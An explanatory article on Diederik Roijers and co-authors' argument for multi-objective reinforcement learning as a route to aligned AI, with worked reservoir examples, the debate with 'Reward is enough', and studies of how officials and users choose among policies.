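# Diederik Roijers's case for multi-objective reward in aligned and safe AI

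## What does Roijers propose, and what is multi-objective reinforcement learning?

Diederik Roijers, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence, and his co-authors argue that a machine that learns from rewards should receive a separate reward for each thing people care about. A computer can use these rewards to work out several good ways of behaving, each balancing the goals differently. The people responsible for the outcome then look at what each one achieves and choose between them.

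The proposal comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, or MORL, a branch of reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent (a program or robot that acts on its surroundings) by giving it a number after each action, and the agent learns to collect as high a total as it can. This single number is called a scalar reward. Engineers who care about several goals usually combine them into one number before training starts, for instance by deciding that one flood counts as much as forty days of failed irrigation. In MORL, they keep the goals separate. After each action, the agent receives a vector reward, which is a list with one number per objective. Roijers and his colleagues developed such methods for problems like traffic control, medical treatment and water management. Some of them, including Roijers, now also apply the argument for keeping goals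 separate to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to.

### Roijers and his co-authors

Roijers was born in Nijmegen in 1985. *D.M. Roijers, 1985*, his entry in the University of Amsterdam's academic register, dates his doctorate to 24 May 2016 and gives his thesis title as *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*. The computer scientists Shimon Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek supervised the thesis. According to *Diederik Roijers*, a staff biography from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, he later worked on social robots at Oxford, held a research fellowship in Brussels and was an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

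Roijers now works for both Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the City of Amsterdam, according to the university's notice of a doctoral defence in February, which lists him as co-supervisor (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). A research project by Aditi Mishra of Maastricht University, carried out with the city's AI Team, also lists him as a supervisor and as one of the civil servants involved. His job with the city is somewhat relevant to his argument, because he and his co-authors often give a government as the example of who should make the trade-offs.

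Roijers has co-written nearly everything he has published on the subject. The oldest of the main texts, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014), sets out when a problem with several objectives needs methods of its own. Roijers is its first author, alongside Whiteson and two computer scientists in Australia, Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2013. Roijers and Whiteson followed it with a textbook, *Multi-Objective Decision Making*, in 2017. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) is the field's manual for practitioners, and Roijers is the last of its eighteen authors. The most direct statement on safe and ethical AI is *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which he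 wrote with eleven others. It is a reply to four prominent researchers who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

Several texts that Roijers did not co-write make much the same case. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, a 2018 article by Vamplew and others, tied MORL to alignment. Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Dazeley later made the case in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper by Vamplew, Hayes and three others, described what vector rewards could do for pluralistic alignment, which means making AI systems serve people whose values differ. Apart from interview remarks, Roijers seems to have published nothing on alignment as sole author. But he clearly agrees with at least part of his allies' argument, because an August 2026 paper he co-wrote with Vamplew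 cites the 2018 article for the view that multiple rewards help an agent take ethical considerations into account explicitly.

### The basic terms, with a reservoir as example

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. Two objectives matter, water for irrigation and safety from floods. They conflict because a reservoir kept full through the spring gives farmers water in summer but leaves little room for a storm. Hayes and colleagues use a more detailed version of this example. The figures below are invented.

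A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, such as how far to open the gates at a given water level. It may be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or stochastic, with a draw of lots among several. To judge a policy, one adds up the rewards it can expect to bring in, objective by objective. The result is its value vector, which Hayes and colleagues define as

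$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here π is the policy, and each numbered **r** is the vector reward at one step. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The 𝔼 stands for the average over all chance outcomes, including the starting situation. With γ at 0.9, rewards of (2, 1) today and (0, 3) tomorrow add up to (2 + 0, 1 + 2.7), or (2, 3.7). The irrigation and safety rewards are summed separately.

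Say that the agent has only four policies open to it, with these value vectors:

| Policy | Irrigation | Flood safety | Which policy dominates it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | None |
| B | 0 | 10 | None |
| C | 4 | 4 | None |
| D | 3 | 3 | C |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, for a policy π and a rival π′,

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_{P} \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \left(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}\right) \wedge \left(\exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}\right)$$

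C dominates D because it scores 4 on both rewards, while D scores 3. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A gives more irrigation and C gives more safety. The policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C, make up the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A single reward is enough to rank any two policies as better, worse or equal, but with two rewards, dominance can leave some pairs unranked, and ranking those requires another criterion.

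A utility function is a rule that turns a value vector into one number for how good the result is for the user. The simplest is a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.7 on irrigation and 0.3 on safety, A scores 7, C scores 4, and B and D score 3 each. A cautious water board might instead score each policy by the lower of its two values. A and B would then score 0, D would score 3, and C would score highest, with 4. Converting several objectives into one number, by any method, is called scalarisation.

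Nobody ever has to write the utility function down. Roijers and colleagues hold that anyone who picks a policy from a list has reduced the value vectors to a single scale, even if only in their own head. In a short workshop paper, *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) say more bluntly that the user's utility is scalar and that the aim is to maximise it. Roijers therefore accepts that a choice comes down to a single ranking. He objects to having to supply that ranking before the agent has learned anything, when the user may not know it or be able to put it into figures.

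### Which policies are worth computing?

If the utility function is still unknown during training, the computer has to keep more than one policy. A coverage set contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. It can leave out some policies that could be best, because they only tie with others in the set. Whiteson and Roijers (2016) gave an example in *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, a set of tutorial slides. Four policies score (5, 0), (0, 5), (5, 2) and (2, 2) under two possible utility functions. The first and third tie for best under the first function, and the second is best under the other, so the second policy and either of the tied ones are enough to cover both functions.

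How large the coverage set must be depends on what the user might want. In the older approach, which Roijers and his co-authors call axiomatic, researchers assume that the solution is the whole Pareto front. Roijers favours the utility-based approach, in which they start with what they know about the user and work out which policies to look for. Hayes and colleagues break this approach into steps: researchers gather what is known of the user's utility, decide whether stochastic policies are acceptable, derive the kind of set required, pick an algorithm that produces it and, if the set holds several policies, design a way for the user to choose among them.

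The two approaches can give different answers in the reservoir example. Suppose both objectives translate into money at market prices, but the prices vary. Utility is then a weighted sum with unknown weights. If irrigation has weight *w*, policy A is worth 10*w* and policy B is worth 10(1 − *w*). The better of the two is always worth at least 5, while C is always worth 4. Since A or B is better than C at any prices, there is no need to compute C. Once the prices are known and fixed, a single policy is enough.

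Now suppose the water board can say only that more of each objective is better, and it insists on a fixed rule for the gates. Its utility function might be the cautious one, so C has to stay, and the coverage set is A, B and C. This is the Pareto front again, but here it follows from the board's situation. If the board allows random choice and cares only about long-run averages, C can be dropped, because tossing a coin each year between A and B yields (5, 5) on average, which dominates C. Hayes and colleagues cite a more general result from 2009, that mixtures of the policies that are best for some weighted sum are enough to rebuild the entire front.

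The saving hardly matters with four policies, but in realistic problems the front may contain infinitely many. Hayes and colleagues object that computing the full front often takes too much computation and yields many options the user would never want. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey that Roijers co-wrote, extends the same principle to settings with several agents. The utility-based approach has a drawback, though, as the reservoir example shows. An analyst who assumes a weighted sum on little evidence will discard C before the board has seen it, even though a cautious board would want C. Computing the full front avoids that mistake. The approach therefore depends on how well the analyst knows the user, and when that knowledge is poor, it is safer to assume little and compute more.

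### Average results or single results?

The score of the coin toss also depends on whether the board cares about the average over many years or about each year separately. Suppose the board uses the cautious utility function and treats a year as one run. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), it averages the outcomes first and then applies the function. The coin toss averages (5, 5), so it scores 5. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the board scores each year separately and then averages the scores. The toss gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10) in any year, and the function gives 0 for both, so the coin toss scores 0. Policy C scores 4 on both criteria, provided it delivers (4, 4) every year, so it does worse than the coin toss under SER and better under ESR.

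The two criteria are equivalent when the utility function is a weighted sum, but with other utility functions somebody has to decide which criterion fits. A patient undergoes a course of treatment once and benefits little from a good average over other patients, which suggests using ESR, whereas a company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably use averages.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, August 2026) is the latest statement of Roijers's views on this point. In it, he and five co-authors find the existing criteria insufficient. Their example is a company in which three workers of unequal skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A heavy dose in one day does harm, and so do smaller doses that build up over a month or over years, so a responsible employer has to track each day's exposure, each month's exposure and the long-run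 average together. Existing methods apply the utility function on only one of these timescales.

In the paper's experiments, agents learned to draw up monthly schedules, with each worker's exposure as a separate reward. The ESR agent rotated the workers and held everyone near the monthly limit, but sometimes breached the daily limit. The SER agent rotated the two experienced workers and left the novice with too much of the exposure. An agent that applied the utility function day by day mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skills. For the combined case, the utilities from the three timescales were multiplied together, and a search looked for a schedule with a high product. The resulting schedule put the novice on the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent had. By the paper's figures, that task exposes the novice to about 56 units a day, and the daily limit is 25.

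Mertens and colleagues read this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection, which an employer looking at one timescale might miss. They present the experiment as an illustration. It uses invented figures and three training runs per method, and it shows little more than that the criteria can disagree. Another, simpler reason for the novice's exposure is that the utility functions add up the three workers' safety, so a schedule can gain more from protecting two of them than it loses by exposing the third. A function that counted only the worst-off worker's safety would have scored the same schedule close to zero. Separate rewards let an employer see what each worker is exposed to, but the schedule still depends on which utility function someone chooses.

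## Does a single reward hide choices that people should make?

An engineer who trains an agent on a single reward has to decide beforehand how much each objective counts. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual procedure for a reservoir that also generates power. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each step and a penalty for each step on which farmers go short of water. The agent trains on the sum. If the resulting policy is unsatisfactory, the engineer changes the numbers and starts again. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this procedure.

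### Five objections to tuning one reward

They call the procedure semi-blind because the engineer tries only a few of the possible ways to combine the objectives. A policy that seems acceptable may be much worse than one that nobody looked for. They also think that engineers end up making decisions that belong to others. A government should decide how much flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation, but an engineer who sets the penalties has to guess what the government would want. The engineer must also guess how the agent will respond, which is difficult because doubling the reward for power does not necessarily double the power output.

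They object that a single reward makes a robot's choices hard to explain. In their example, a robot has smashed a vase and somebody asks why it did not swerve. If the robot learned from a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected total by, say, 3.451. With separate rewards, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then look for the mistake. If the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, its predictions need correcting. If the prediction was right but the owner would gladly have accepted a small risk of a harmless bump to save the vase, the trade-off needs correcting.

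Hayes and colleagues add that a single reward cannot express every preference, and that people change their minds. When a new government has different priorities for its armed forces, an agent trained on a single reward to plan military purchases has to adapt, and it performs poorly in the meantime. An agent that has already learned a set of policies can switch to another one.

As evidence that the difference matters in practice, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, whose plates run in oil. In *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning* (2012), Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues trained an agent to engage the clutch quickly and smoothly with little loss of torque. Its single reward covered these aims implicitly, and the results were acceptable. In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods* (2013), Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues compared several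 formulas for combining the objectives and searched through their settings. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the later policies were better than the original ones, but they do not say by how much.

The comparison supports the complaint about semi-blind tuning. It gives little support to vector rewards themselves, because the formulas that Brys and colleagues compared all combine the objectives into one number, which a single-objective method then maximises. The improvement seems to have come from systematically trying many single rewards. Frommann (2026) notes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* that the choice of formula matters in engineering design too, because it influences which compromise results and what the preference settings mean.

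### What a weighted sum leaves out

Tuning can go wrong, as the reservoir example shows. Policy A scores 10 for irrigation and 0 for flood safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. Suppose an engineer combines the two rewards in a weighted sum and tries several weights on irrigation, with the rest on safety.

| Weight on irrigation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy the agent learns |
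|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | B |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 | B |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4 | A |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | A |

Changing the weight from 0.2 to 0.49 has no effect, but changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the agent from ignoring irrigation to ignoring floods. The agent doesn't learn C at any weight, so an engineer who sees only A and B could easily conclude that the dam allows no compromise. If C had scored 6 on both objectives, the agent would have learned it at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In their reply to "Reward is enough", Vamplew and colleagues, including Roijers, state the general rule that no weighted sum favours a policy in a concave region of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

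A cautious water board, which judges a policy by the lower of its two values, would want C. Giving the agent the lower of the two rewards at every step also fails to capture this preference. Suppose C earns (0, 4) in spring, when the reservoir has room for a storm, and (4, 0) in summer, when farmers get their water. The lower value is 0 in each season, so the agent would get no reward for C, even though the year's total is (4, 4), which the board scores at 4. Most reinforcement learning methods depend on splitting a total into the reward now and the rewards to come, and a non-linear utility function does not split this way. Applying utility at every step does suit some problems, such as Mertens and colleagues' example of a car that hits things, where many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash.

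The argument for C also depends on whether the board would let chance decide. The yearly coin toss between A and B beats C on the long-run average (SER) but loses to it when the board judges each year separately (ESR). Hayes and colleagues rule out random policies for some dam decisions, because nobody should accept a policy that might empty the reservoir onto a town. So C is the right choice if the board judges each year separately or refuses to choose at random, and with floods both seem likely. But the example shows only that a weighted sum can miss a good policy, not how often this happens in real problems.

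### The case for a single reward

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. Reward here means a single number at each step. Silver and colleagues write that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. It can also come from a person who watches the agent and gives it a thumbs-up, which covers goals that people recognise only when they see them.

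Their best example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without a separate reward for any of them. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to make trade-offs from one number. But influence and territory matter in Go only as means to winning, so the rules of the game determine what each is worth, whereas no such rules determine how much irrigation is worth a flood.

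Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case that they expect a solution to the general problem to cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. This exchange settles little, because anyone who knows the utility function can turn a problem with several rewards into one with a single objective. Sutton had gone further in 2015, according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. After they gave a talk on the subject, he told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

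Sutton's point doesn't depend on his view of intelligence. If an agent works out a value vector and then applies a utility function to it, it is arguably doing ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that their method includes this step, but say that their agent receives the separate rewards and combines them internally, whereas in the usual approach someone combines them before the agent receives them. This difference matters if people want to look at the separate values or change the utility function later, but is otherwise mostly a question of what to call the method.

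Sutton's view rests on the reward hypothesis, his claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a history of everything the agent observes and does, or a lottery over such histories. They show that the hypothesis holds exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms.

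| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step |

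The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that one number can measure how good a whole history is. The fifth makes it possible to build up that number step by step:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t* is one step, *h* is the history that follows it, and *u* is the value of a history. The reward *r* and the discount γ depend only on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

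Reasonable goals can violate the axioms, so this result supports the single reward less than it may seem to. Abel, Precup, Singh and colleagues (2021) had already begun to test the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. As Bowling and colleagues explain, they found goals that no Markov reward can express. One such goal is for an agent to act differently in two situations, regardless of which action it takes in which. Bowling and colleagues also accept a later result that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones. They add that the extra goals always break at least one axiom, so a defender of vector rewards has to explain why anyone should have such goals.

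Under SER, the cautious board breaks the independence axiom. Policies A and B both score 0, so the board is indifferent between them. The axiom requires it to stay indifferent when each policy is mixed half and half with B. But mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which scores 5, while mixing B with itself still scores 0, so the board prefers the first mixture. Under ESR, the coin toss also scores 0, and the board satisfies the first four axioms. It breaks only the fifth, because the value of more irrigation depends on how safe the year has been so far. Bowling and colleagues overcome a similar problem, with an agent that dislikes variable results, by adding information about the past to what the agent observes.

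### How much can a single reward be made to do?

The same fix works for the reservoir. The engineer keeps a running total for each objective and gives the agent no reward until the end of the year, when the reward is the lower of the two totals. Policies A and B earn 0 and C earns 4, so the agent has good reason to learn C. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe this method themselves, using an agent that must reach a threshold on one objective while maximising another. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Xin-Qiang Cai and others that shows how to convert any ESR problem into one with a scalar reward and the same best policy. Hayes and colleagues write that a non-linear utility function makes it mathematically impossible, in many reinforcement learning frameworks, to combine the rewards in advance. That is true if the agent must get a meaningful reward at each step and cannot see its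 totals, but it is not true of single rewards in general.

But this repair requires the designer to know the utility function before training. It also gives the agent no feedback until the end of the run, which slows learning. Silver and colleagues themselves call intermediate feedback essential when experience is very long or never ends, though AlphaZero shows that a reward at the end can be enough in a game. If chance affects outcomes, the agent must also see its running totals, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reasonably ask why it should not then learn directly from those totals.

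They also point out that an agent rewarded in this way can pursue only ESR. If the board cares about the average over ten years, the engineer can partly get around this by treating the ten years as one run and rewarding the agent at the end. The agent could then alternate between A and B and average (5, 5) without tossing a coin. But it would wait ten years for each reward, at least in simulation, and the method assumes that somebody knows how long a run should be. In the toxic workplace that Mertens and colleagues studied, no single length would work. The computer there still maximised a single number, the product of three utilities, but that number was not a sum of rewards for separate steps.

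*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, April 2026), which Roijers did not co-write, identifies another drawback. Its example is an agent that receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random on its first step and then chooses between the same two rewards. If the agent's utility is the lower of its two totals, it should choose the reward it did not get the first time, which gives (4, 4) and a utility of 4 every time. An agent that cannot see its first reward chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

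The agent in this example still needs rewards after training to keep its totals up to date, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy and a single reward. A robot that folds clothes or handles liquids might therefore have to keep thermal cameras and motion sensors that engineers had installed only for training. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards instead. But the model can mislead the agent, because it predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), which the agent never gets. If there is also a route that always gives (3, 3), an agent without access to the real rewards should take it and score 3. It learns to do so only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the start.

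This problem comes from the non-linear utility function, although Vamplew and Foale present it as a difference between multi-objective and ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that receives one scalar reward at the end of the run, and has to track its totals, therefore faces the same problem. The problem disappears in some settings, for example if nothing happens by chance. It may be minor for a reservoir, since a water board presumably measures its water levels and deliveries anyway.

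Vamplew and colleagues make another claim that needs narrowing in their reply to "Reward is enough". They write that no scalar value can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective takes absolute priority and the others only break ties. If the board puts safety first, it ranks the policies B, C, D, A, where D achieves 3 on both objectives. Multiplying safety by 100 and adding irrigation gives scores of 1,000, 404, 303 and 10, which are in the same order. This works because the safety values differ by at least 1 and irrigation never exceeds 10. If safety is continuous, two policies may differ by so little that irrigation outweighs the difference, however large the multiplier. The claim therefore holds for continuous values but not for a finite list of policies, which can always be given scores in the right order.

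### Seeing the options before choosing

None of these repairs helps a board that does not yet know what it wants. If it can see what A, B and C achieve, it can work out its preference from those options, but a single reward requires it to state its preference before seeing the results. A government could address the complaint that engineers make the decision by giving the engineer its own weights, but officials who chose 0.49 over 0.51 would not know that they were giving up all irrigation.

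The advantage for explanation is real, but it does not require training on a vector. Engineers could train the robot on a weighted sum, keep separate predictions for damage to property and collisions with the dog, and use those predictions to answer the question about the vase. Vamplew and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that single-objective systems can report only what situation they perceived and that their action maximised reward. That is true of a system whose engineers discarded the separate predictions. However, the predictions would cover only the policy that the agent learned and the alternatives it considered, so in the reservoir example they would not include C.

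Choosing late also takes more computation. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more of it, increasingly so as objectives are added, and that researchers have done less to make them efficient. But they report that in their own work on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents took much more tuning to find a safe policy for some problems. Learning several policies at once may save effort overall if preferences change often, but there is little reason to do so if the utility function is known and stable.

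Engineers still shape the decision when rewards are separate, because they choose what to measure and how. An engineer who scores flood safety by the number of floods in a year has decided that a flooded field counts as much as a flooded town, and the board will not see that choice in the list of policies.

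## How would people with different values choose what the agent does?

Once a computer has produced a list of policies, somebody has to choose one, and the people affected may want different things. In their reply to "Reward is enough", Vamplew and colleagues, including Roijers, treat such disagreement as basic to ethics. They note that philosophers disagree on many ethical questions, moral intuitions differ between political parties, and priorities change over time. They therefore don't expect anyone to specify an AI system's rewards correctly, especially on the first attempt.

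Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should limit travel time, energy use and the expected harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers. They do not "own the utility" of the car, since other people will use it, and they may not bear the final responsibility for putting it on the road. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that other people must settle the trade-offs and need a clear account of the options. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to engineers, but it does not establish who should decide instead. Owners, passengers, regulators and pedestrians all have some claim, though pedestrians never get to choose the car's policy.

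### From a set of policies to a decision

Hayes and colleagues make the choice the last of the five steps in their utility-based approach. Their own examples show what each step involves.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Gather what is known about the user's utility | Goods on an open market have prices, so a weighted sum fits |
| 2. Decide which kinds of policy are acceptable | Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine |
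| 3. Derive the set of policies required | If prices fluctuate, the set needs a best policy for every combination of prices |
| 4. Select or design an algorithm | One policy is enough if the utility function is known and stable |
| 5. Design a way for the user to choose | The user can look through a small set, but a large one calls for questions about preferences |

Hayes and colleagues use the term "decision support" for cases in which the user's preferences are unknown or hard to state, so the user chooses a policy only after seeing what each one achieves. For a lake with many stakeholders, they have a local council or government make this choice collectively.

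Decision support is practical for people who disagree because it leaves the utility function implicit. In the reservoir example, two members of the water board could both vote for policy C, one out of fear of floods and the other out of dislike for extremes, without agreeing on a weight. But Hayes and colleagues do not explain how a council should decide when its members want different policies.

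Once a policy is chosen, a reviewer inspects its results, either after an incident or at regular intervals, so that whatever went wrong can be corrected. Vamplew and colleagues call this cycle review and adjust. They would correct a bad trade-off, like the robot's choice between the vase and the dog, by selecting another policy, and would correct bad predictions with more training. If an objective was missing, engineers have to change the system itself. The reviewer may be a human, the AI system or another AI system, so the cycle does not by itself keep people in charge.

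Hayes and colleagues give an example of a missing objective. An agent controls traffic in part of a city, and pollution is one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The engineers should then split the pollution objective in two, one for pollution overall and one for pollution near sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

Choosing the objectives is therefore a value judgement. The list of policies would not have shown this, just as it does not show how an engineer counts floods. Somebody had to draw the map and think of the school. People who live beside a busy road might have an equally good complaint, but they get their own objective only if a reviewer notices them.

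The choice of measures can mislead in the same way. Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, including Roijers, found this in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022), which studied how Belgium could have left its first lockdown. Their agent worked in a simulation built on an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policy makers. For each week from 4 May to the end of August 2020, it set how much work, school and leisure contact to allow. One reward counted hospital admissions, and the other counted missed contacts as a stand-in for the burden on society.

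The learned policies were almost all better than a comparison set of 100 policies with fixed restrictions, in some cases by more than 20,000 admissions for the same number of missed contacts. But some lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Admissions were rising again when the simulation stopped, so the totals still looked good, and a minister who saw only the two totals could have picked one of these policies. Reymond and colleagues noticed the problem because infections, which this version of the agent did not count, had already risen steeply. They recommend that experts in public health, economics and education interpret the results carefully. The study shows that a computer can produce such options, but no minister or official chose among them, so it did not test whether a government could use them.

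### Have people chosen this way?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of Amsterdam's traffic lights, *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), in which the researchers worked with two municipal traffic experts. The city's software simulated two hours of rush hour in one of its busiest areas under 256 settings. Eleven objectives measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of road user. Removing the dominated settings left 75.

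A program showed the experts a few of the 75 settings and asked which they preferred, so they did not have to read through them all. This process is known as preference elicitation. From the answers, the program estimated the expert's utility function and how uncertain the estimate was at each point. It then proposed the setting with the largest expected improvement on the best one so far. In one version, the expert compared two settings at a time, and in the other, the expert ranked each new setting among all those seen before.

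Both experts finished each version within about six minutes, found the tool useful and preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking, which is encouraging, but different settings when comparing pairs. At least one expert's choice must therefore have changed with the version used. This matters for a method meant to find out what people want. Two experts are too few to tell how common it is. Zintgraf and colleagues do not say whether the city used the chosen setting.

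They also collected 50 responses from online workers, who chose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. The workers followed the preferences of an invented person so the researchers could check the answers. Ranking was again the most popular method, but all the methods led to jobs of similar quality. This test shows that people can operate the tool, but it gives little evidence of whether they can work out their own preferences, because the researchers supplied the preferences.

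Other users may have less patience than traffic experts. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (2026), with Roijers as last author, report on a project to help people with limited mobility find their way around Amsterdam. In interviews, these people were unwilling to interact with a route planner more than a couple of times and would often settle for a satisfactory route. The planner therefore shows one route, and the user chooses what to improve, such as the number of crossings. The planner then looks for a route that does better on that point, and the user keeps whichever they prefer.

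The researchers tested the planner on a real journey in the Osdorp-Midden district, with 50 simulated users. Seven routes were undominated, ranging from 568 metres with eight crossings to 1,335 metres with two. The planner took 4.7 seconds on average to find a route, whereas computing all seven took 70 seconds. It also tended to find a good route in fewer rounds than Zintgraf and colleagues' method. People with limited mobility helped shape the design, but Speziali and colleagues have not yet tested the planner with them.

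Someone who stops after two rounds with the route planner gets a route quickly but may miss a better one. Hayes and colleagues similarly criticised engineers who tune a single reward, because they stop at an acceptable policy without seeing the alternatives. The route planner's user at least makes their own choice, and a mediocre walking route does little harm, but a council deciding about floods should see more of the options.

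### How quickly the options multiply

Showing everything becomes impractical as objectives are added. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, and each has an independent random value on each objective. With two objectives, one can sort the policies from best to worst on the first. The policy in place *k* is undominated only if it has the highest value so far on the second, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7. Each further objective repeats the step:

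$$E_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E_{d-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad E_1(k) = 1$$

Here *E* is the expected number of undominated policies among *n* policies with *d* objectives. For 1,000 policies, *E* is about 29 with three objectives, 157 with five and 765 with ten. With ten objectives, Pareto dominance removes less than a quarter of the policies.

Real objectives are often related, which leaves fewer settings to choose from. Long queues and long delays, for example, presumably tend to occur together. If the eleven traffic objectives in Amsterdam had been independent, about 238 of the 256 settings would have remained instead of 75. But 75 is still too many to compare by eye on eleven objectives.

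In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, including Roijers, reviewed methods for helping people choose from such sets of solutions. They write that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions and that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. Charts become cluttered, and most tools are meant for researchers and engineers. How to support a city council remains, in their words, "a largely open question". They found few systematic studies of who the decision makers are or what help they need, so much of the work rests on researchers' assumptions.

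This finding is awkward for Roijers's argument, which depends on people making an informed choice. The survey offers some support for letting them choose late, citing psychological research suggesting that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose. But if so, the order and form in which a program presents the options may help create the preference, which would fit the traffic experts' results.

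### When everyone has to live with one policy

Vamplew, Hayes and three others proposed in 2024 that vector rewards could serve pluralistic alignment. How well they can do so depends on whether people with different values can have different policies. In route planning, one person can take the short route with eight crossings while another takes the long one with two, without having to agree. But a dam has only one set of gates, so the people it affects have to share a policy. Osika and colleagues describe a case on the Nile in which Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt need to agree on how much water to release from four reservoirs. The three governments can use a list of policies to see what they would each give up under each option, but they still have to decide which one to accept.

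Voting can settle such a disagreement, but it does not always produce a winner. Suppose the water board's three members judge the reservoir policies as follows.

| Member | How the member judges a policy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Weighted sum, with 0.7 on irrigation | A, C, B |
| Shopkeeper | Weighted sum, with 0.45 on irrigation | B, A, C |
| Engineer | The lower of the two values, with ties going to the safer policy | C, B, A |

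Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the policy. The board ends up with C if it votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C, but it ends up with A if it starts with B and C.

If the members' scores are added up, C wins with 12 points, against 11.5 for A and 8.5 for B. But the farmer could just as well have used a scale twice as large, and then A would win. The board would face the same disagreement with a single reward, because whoever set that reward would have to resolve it. Separate rewards make the disagreement visible, but the board still needs a rule for resolving it.

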